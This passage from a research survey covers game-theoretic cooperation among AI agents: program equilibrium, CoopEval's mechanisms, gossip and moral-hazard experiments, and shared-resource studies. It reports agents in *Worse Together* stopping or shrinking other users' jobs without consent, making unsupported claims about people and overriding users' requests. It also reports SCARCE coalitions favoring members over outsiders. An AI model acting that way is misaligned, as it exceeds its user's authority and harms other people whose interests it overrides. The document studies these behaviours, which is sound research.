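A player who reveals its program gives others a chance to exploit it, and how much it loses depends on the program. One that always cooperates gets 0 against any selfish player who reads it. Oesterheld's program loses very little, because even against a permanent defector it averages 1 − ε, or 0.9 if ε is 0.1, compared with 1 for mutual defection. A naive learner earns 1.46 when paired with LOLA and 1.01 when paired with another naive learner, so it gains from the pairing, although LOLA earns more.

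The danger is greater in games where the players disagree about which outcome is best. A program that responds sensibly to everything gives other players a reason to commit first. In the game of Chicken described earlier, suppose player 2 reveals a program that reads the other's code and makes the best reply. Player 1 can then submit a program that always goes straight. Player 2's program swerves and gets 0, when player 2 could have had 2 if player 1 had swerved instead.

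Displaying false code is a more basic problem because it defeats even a well-designed program. If A displays Oesterheld's program but runs one that always defects, B's program simulates the displayed code and cooperates, so A gets 3 and B gets 0. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner exclude this from their experiments by assuming perfect transparency, and Tennenholtz's theorem also assumes that the displayed code is the code that runs.

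Someone therefore has to check that the displayed code is the code that runs. Suppose that, with probability *v*, an inspector compares the two before play and tells B if they differ, in which case both players defect. A player who shows a false copy then averages 3 − 2*v*, and so gains nothing by it if *v* is at least one half. The inspector needs access to the machines and the trust of both players, but does not have to know the exact payoffs or choose anyone's action. A smart contract, a program that runs on a public blockchain, can serve the same purpose for simple code, since everyone can see what runs. Without such a check, B discovers the false copy only when A defects. Only the threat of losing B's future cooperation can then deter A, so cooperation depends on A's patience, which reading the code was supposed to make unnecessary.

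## Language-model agents acting for different users

People increasingly delegate tasks to language-model agents, which encounter other people's agents in markets, shared calendars and shared computing systems. These agents usually cannot read one another's code, so they have to cooperate through repeated dealings, reputations, contracts or ordinary conversation, if they cooperate at all.

### Four mechanisms compared

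The prisoner's dilemma payoffs used here come from CoopEval, a test suite that compares several mechanisms on the same models and games. Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximize their own points: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning.

Two of the four games are the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game described earlier. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differ, both players get the lower number, and the player who named it also takes 2 from the other. If both name 5, both get 5, but a player who names 4 against a 5 gets 6. Players can also gain by undercutting 4 and 3, so selfish players end up at 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the proceeds. If both cooperate,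 each gets 10. The partner could keep everything and get 20, so a wary investor holds back and both get 4.

Under repetition, agents kept the same partners, saw the last three rounds and knew there was an 80 percent chance of another round. Under reputation, they changed partners every round. In the simpler form they saw their new partner's recent record, and in the fuller form they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners. Under mediation, each agent proposed a plan for a mediator, the agents voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator. Contracts worked the same way, except that each agent proposed a set of payments and later decided whether to accept the winning contract.

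Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these mechanisms can work in theory. If an outcome is better for every player than some Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, players can reach that outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. This holds under mediation and contracts, and also under repetition and the fuller form of reputation if δ is high enough. The proofs all adapt the grim trigger strategy.

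The theorem needs the fuller form of reputation because players must distinguish justified punishment from unprovoked defection, and it also requires them to see the whole history. For the simpler form, and for records that go back only a few rounds, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that a cooperative Nash equilibrium exists, which may rest on threats that nobody would want to carry out. The agents in the experiments saw only three rounds, so only this weaker guarantee applied to them. Under every mechanism, it also remains an equilibrium for everyone to defect.

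The models' results differed much more than the theorem suggests. In the table, 0 percent means everyone defects and 100 percent means everyone cooperates fully.

| Mechanism | Share of the cooperative gain | Share after better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, simpler form | 32% | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller form | 23% | not calculated |
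| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, cooperated about half the time in three of the games. The other five almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned step by step.

The last column comes from a simulation in which users switch to agents that score better. All six models start out equally common, and those that earn more against the current mix become more common over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, the other models exploit GPT-4o until it dies out, and the little cooperation there was disappears too. With a mechanism, the models that cooperate poorly become less common. Under mediation, GPT-4o earned only 24 percent of the cooperative gain, compared with 86 percent for Claude, and it often failed to delegate even when that was the better choice. As such models become rare, the remaining ones meet more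 reliable partners and earn more. The simulation changes only how common the six models are, so it cannot predict how newly trained models would play.

Contracts did better than mediation in the original mix mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen accepted contracts more consistently than they delegated to a mediator. Some models designed poor proposals, but one good proposal was often enough because all the agents could vote for it. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as keeping the money, whatever the others did. In the trust game, most models' contracts did so only 50 to 67 percent of the time.

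Unlike contracts and repetition, mediation reached its result with the help of a central coordinator.

### Why more history lowered cooperation

With the simpler form of reputation, agents achieved about two thirds of the cooperative gain in the trust game but only 4 percent in the traveler's dilemma.

Tewolde and colleagues also varied how many past rounds agents saw in the prisoner's dilemma. Under the fuller form, agents averaged 1.54 points when they saw two rounds, 1.36 when they saw three and 1.41 when they saw four. When the chance of another round rose from 70 to 90 percent, the average under the simpler form fell from 1.54 to 1.32, although theory predicts that a longer expected future makes cooperation easier. Neither change made much difference under repetition.

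Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models handle long records poorly, as Liu and colleagues found in repeated games. The way the agents used the records suggests a more specific cause, which is that longer records gave them more reasons to defect and hardly any to cooperate. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, every model except the two Gemini versions free-rode or undercut in 50 to 100 percent of first rounds, which meant many records began with a defection. Agents then defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had just defected. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record at all.

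### What the experimenters supplied

CoopEval's agents had several advantages they would seldom have in a real market. Their instructions listed every player's payoff for every outcome. The records of past actions contained no errors. The researchers' software carried out every payment and every mediator's plan, so no agent could accept a contract and then refuse to pay. The vote also left only one proposal in force. Tewolde and colleagues point out that agents choosing among many similar proposals would face a severe coordination problem.

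The 80 percent figure for contracts therefore shows what agents can achieve when they know exactly what each of them gives up by cooperating and nobody can default. If each agent knew only what it would give up itself, even perfectly rational agents would miss some worthwhile deals, as Myerson and Satterthwaite proved. In other recent experiments, the agents lack some of this information.

### Hidden actions and hidden payoffs

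In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) paired agents in a game where one, the donor, can give up an amount *c* so that the other gains a larger benefit *b*. Only those two agents see what the donor does. They never meet again, and each switches roles for its next encounter. Zhu and colleagues argue that a selfish donor should never give, because nobody who could reward the gift will learn of it. Four reasoning models, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, never gave.

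The researchers then let each recipient send a public message about the donor. If the messages are truthful and agents refuse to help anyone who has wrongly refused others, a donor who gives pays *c* now and can expect *b* in the next round. Giving is worthwhile if δ*b* ≥ *c*, or

δ ≥ *c*/*b*.

With gossip, the four reasoning models gave between 69 and 100 percent of the time. They cooperated less when the researchers lowered δ, and mostly refused to give when they knew which round would be last. Some conventional chat models gave even when giving could not benefit them.

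Agents could lie in their messages, but lying did not destroy cooperation. Two agents who always refused to give, praised each other and slandered everyone else usually earned less than the honest agents, who compared the messages with their own experience. The wording of the messages mattered more, since cooperation dropped sharply when the researchers replaced them with a 0 or 1 and did not say which was good.

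These results are much better than CoopEval's for reputation, and several differences between the settings could explain this. Zhu and colleagues used a δ of 0.99, compared with 0.8 in CoopEval, and report results for one model at a time, whereas CoopEval mixed strong and weak models. Zhu and colleagues' agents also received a judgment from someone who had been there, rather than a list of moves to interpret.

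Gossip requires at least one witness. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studies effort that others cannot trace to the agent who made it. An agent can earn 0.35 from a task of its own or pay a fee to check another agent's options for a hidden hazard and post an anonymous warning. In the simplest version, the other agent follows a script, and a check always earns the pair 1 point, which they split in a proportion set in advance. The check costs the agent its 0.35 plus the fee, *k*, so a selfish agent should check only if its share of the point is above

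0.35 + *k*.

If the fee is 0.10, for example, a check that costs 0.45 points produces one point, but an agent loses by making the check if it receives less than 0.45 points of that gain.

GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule almost exactly. It never checked when checking meant a net loss of 0.05, and always checked when it meant a net gain of 0.05. Claude Fable 5 checked in 98 percent of the cases where it would lose by checking, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46 percent. Both Claude models understood the payoffs perfectly, and their explanations sometimes put the other agent's safety first. But this pattern of checking at a loss did not carry over to the full game, in which both agents made their own choices. In that game, Fable 5 checked 56 percent of the time when checks were free and only 6 percent when the fee was 0.15.

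Teams can also get good results with very little checking. Malenfant used a program to repeatedly rewrite the agents' instructions to improve their scores. With Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, the share of teams that avoided every hazard rose from 22 to 100 percent, while the rate of checking fell from 51 percent to almost zero. The new instructions relied on a pattern in the training games, where the most attractive option was always the dangerous one. When Malenfant reversed the pattern, no team succeeded.

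Agents may also be unsure of the payoffs. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) studies agents that see one another's actions but only their own payoffs, which vary at random around an unknown average. Each agent repeatedly picks a guess about its own average payoffs and the others' strategies, with probability proportional to how well the guess fits what it has seen, and plays the best reply to it. Kang proves that play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The main conditions are that the agents' possible guesses include the true payoffs and strategies, and that experience eventually rules out the wrong guesses that matter.

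The agents do not need to learn one another's payoffs, but the theorem does not guarantee cooperation, since permanent defection is also a Nash equilibrium. How far ahead agents plan affects which equilibria they can reach. Agents that predict only the next move settle on an equilibrium of the one-shot game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defection. Simulations with a small model, Qwen 3.5-27B, matched these predictions.

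### One agent for everyone or one agent each

In all these games, the agents had only a few actions to choose from. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave agents office-like tasks in 77 scenarios where several users share something scarce. They compared one agent serving all the users with teams in which each user had their own agent.

In one task, 4 to 16 researchers share a budget for running jobs overnight. In a typical scenario, the jobs would need almost three times the budget, so the researchers' agents must decide which to drop. The agents can infer how important each job is only from what its owner says about deadlines and consequences. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a share of the value of the best feasible plan.

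| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for all users | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, without messages | 7% | 2% |

The single agent reads every user's request, while each team member starts with only its own user's request. This helps explain why messages mattered so much, but even teams that could exchange messages achieved less than half as much as the single agent.

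As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Larger teams also spent more of the budget on jobs they never finished, which was the factor most closely associated with their lower scores.

Other agents overstepped by stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this about four to seven times per run, Sonnet 5 did it about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more total value than other runs of the same scenario, though users whose jobs were stopped may still object.

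In a task where personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip, an agent said something about a person that its information did not support in more than half of the Claude teams' runs. Claude Opus 5 judged whether such claims were supported, even for its own teams, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones. In 65 to 77 percent of runs, depending on the model, an agent also made a change that contradicted another user's request, such as removing a dish that the user had asked for. Paliskara and colleagues did not show that either behavior caused the teams' poor results. A delay in reading messages may have mattered more. Someone had almost always sent the user's request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent of runs.

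The remedies that worked differed from task to task:

- With the shared budget, the researchers added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own. Teams of 4 and 8 did better than the single agent if the lead had instructions to rank jobs by value.
- For shared orders, a lead made almost no difference. Preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued 73 percent of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46 percent when the researchers simply ran them again.
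- At a fully booked clinic, where agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients, stricter booking instructions raised the success of Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 percent. The single agent, without these instructions, reached 84 percent.

### Incentives or coordination?

An incentive failure occurs when an agent does better by not cooperating, even if it knows exactly what the others will do. A coordination failure occurs when agents do not find or carry out an available common plan that none of them would gain by leaving. Contracts and punishments address incentive failures but may do little for coordination failures.

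In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues used four social dilemmas to test incentives. They also included a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together and neither gains by leaving if the other stays. The models needed only to coordinate, but without a mechanism they averaged 3.7 points out of 5.

The tasks in *Worse Together* involve both problems. The owner of an unimportant job loses if the group drops it, so the owner's agent has a reason to resist. But self-interest cannot explain why an agent would never start its own user's jobs, or why agents in the clinic often gave their own patients a later appointment or a place on a waiting list. In the scenarios that spread the facts over several calls, some agent had all the facts about the patient's urgency for 80 percent of the patients whom Opus 5 teams failed.

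The clearest evidence comes from a task in which agents for four programmers had to get corrections into a shared program before a deadline, without enough time for all four. Opus 5 teams achieved 81 percent of the best possible value, compared with 92 percent for the single agent. When the researchers told every agent the release manager's order of priority, Opus 5 teams reached about 97 percent, even without a lead. The researchers had not changed the payoffs or added a penalty, so the teams had mainly lacked a shared plan. These tests were small, with five runs per scenario. The lead agent's success in the shared-budget task is harder to interpret because it was told to create as much total value as possible. It may have helped by organizing the others or by having a different goal from theirs.

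The distinction also affects how much agents should see. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) let ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, observe between none and all of the others' past actions in six games. Seeing more tended to help or make no difference when the group gained from agents doing the same thing, but tended to do harm when agents could free-ride or crowd one another out. In a public goods game, the group did best when agents saw no individual actions. The agents mostly imitated what they saw, so greater visibility spread free-riding. A more capable model might instead use what it sees to punish defectors, but Ilami and Heydari tested only Qwen2.5-7B.

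### Rules that coding agents made for themselves

Some newer models do use what they remember about one another. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), five coding agents shared one machine while each tried to recreate a different program. An agent could run or test code only during its turn on the machine. Each had a private deadline, usually 25 minutes per program, and 1,000 private credits to bid for time. Before each round of turns, the agents announced bids, exchanged private messages and voted on the order. Each agent worked on up to four programs in a row.

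The researchers told the agents to decide mainly by the bids. Newer models added rules of their own, returning favors, protecting their reputations, settling ties by precedent and agreeing to take turns. Some gave up a better place to honor an earlier deal, and one explained that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment." Unlike CoopEval's contracts, nobody enforced these deals, so they depended on the agents expecting to meet again.

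| Share of negotiation rounds with | Claude Opus 5 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned or promised favors | 19% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Concern for reputation | 30% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Coalitions | 14% | 27% | 0% | 0% |

Other language models sorted the rounds into these categories, so the percentages are approximate. But memory clearly mattered, since all three behaviors disappeared when GLM-5.3 agents could not remember earlier rounds. Older and cheaper models relied on simpler conventions, such as letting the shortest job go first.

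Deadlines were private, so an agent could not verify another's claim of urgency, but bids gave some indication. In the first task, GLM-5.3 agents close to their deadlines bid 101 credits on average, and those with more time bid 46. By the third task, agents close to their deadlines bid 70 and the others bid 225, apparently because agents that were almost out of time had learned that they could no longer finish and stopped competing. Extra money gave only a temporary advantage. An agent that started with 1,500 credits won first place in 45 percent of rounds while it still had most of them, but in only 11 percent once it had spent more than two thirds.

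The agents' rules could also work against outsiders. In a few percent of rounds with some models, coalition members favored one another over an outsider with an equally good claim. A standing agreement to take turns resembles the Kumatori builders' bidding ring, since both replace competition between bids with a private arrangement.

Kumar and colleagues did not establish whether these rules helped the group finish more work, which would require a comparison with a central scheduler. Some of the relationships broke down into bidding wars in later rounds, perhaps because the agents wrote a report after each program and tended to abandon any strategy that had not got the program finished.
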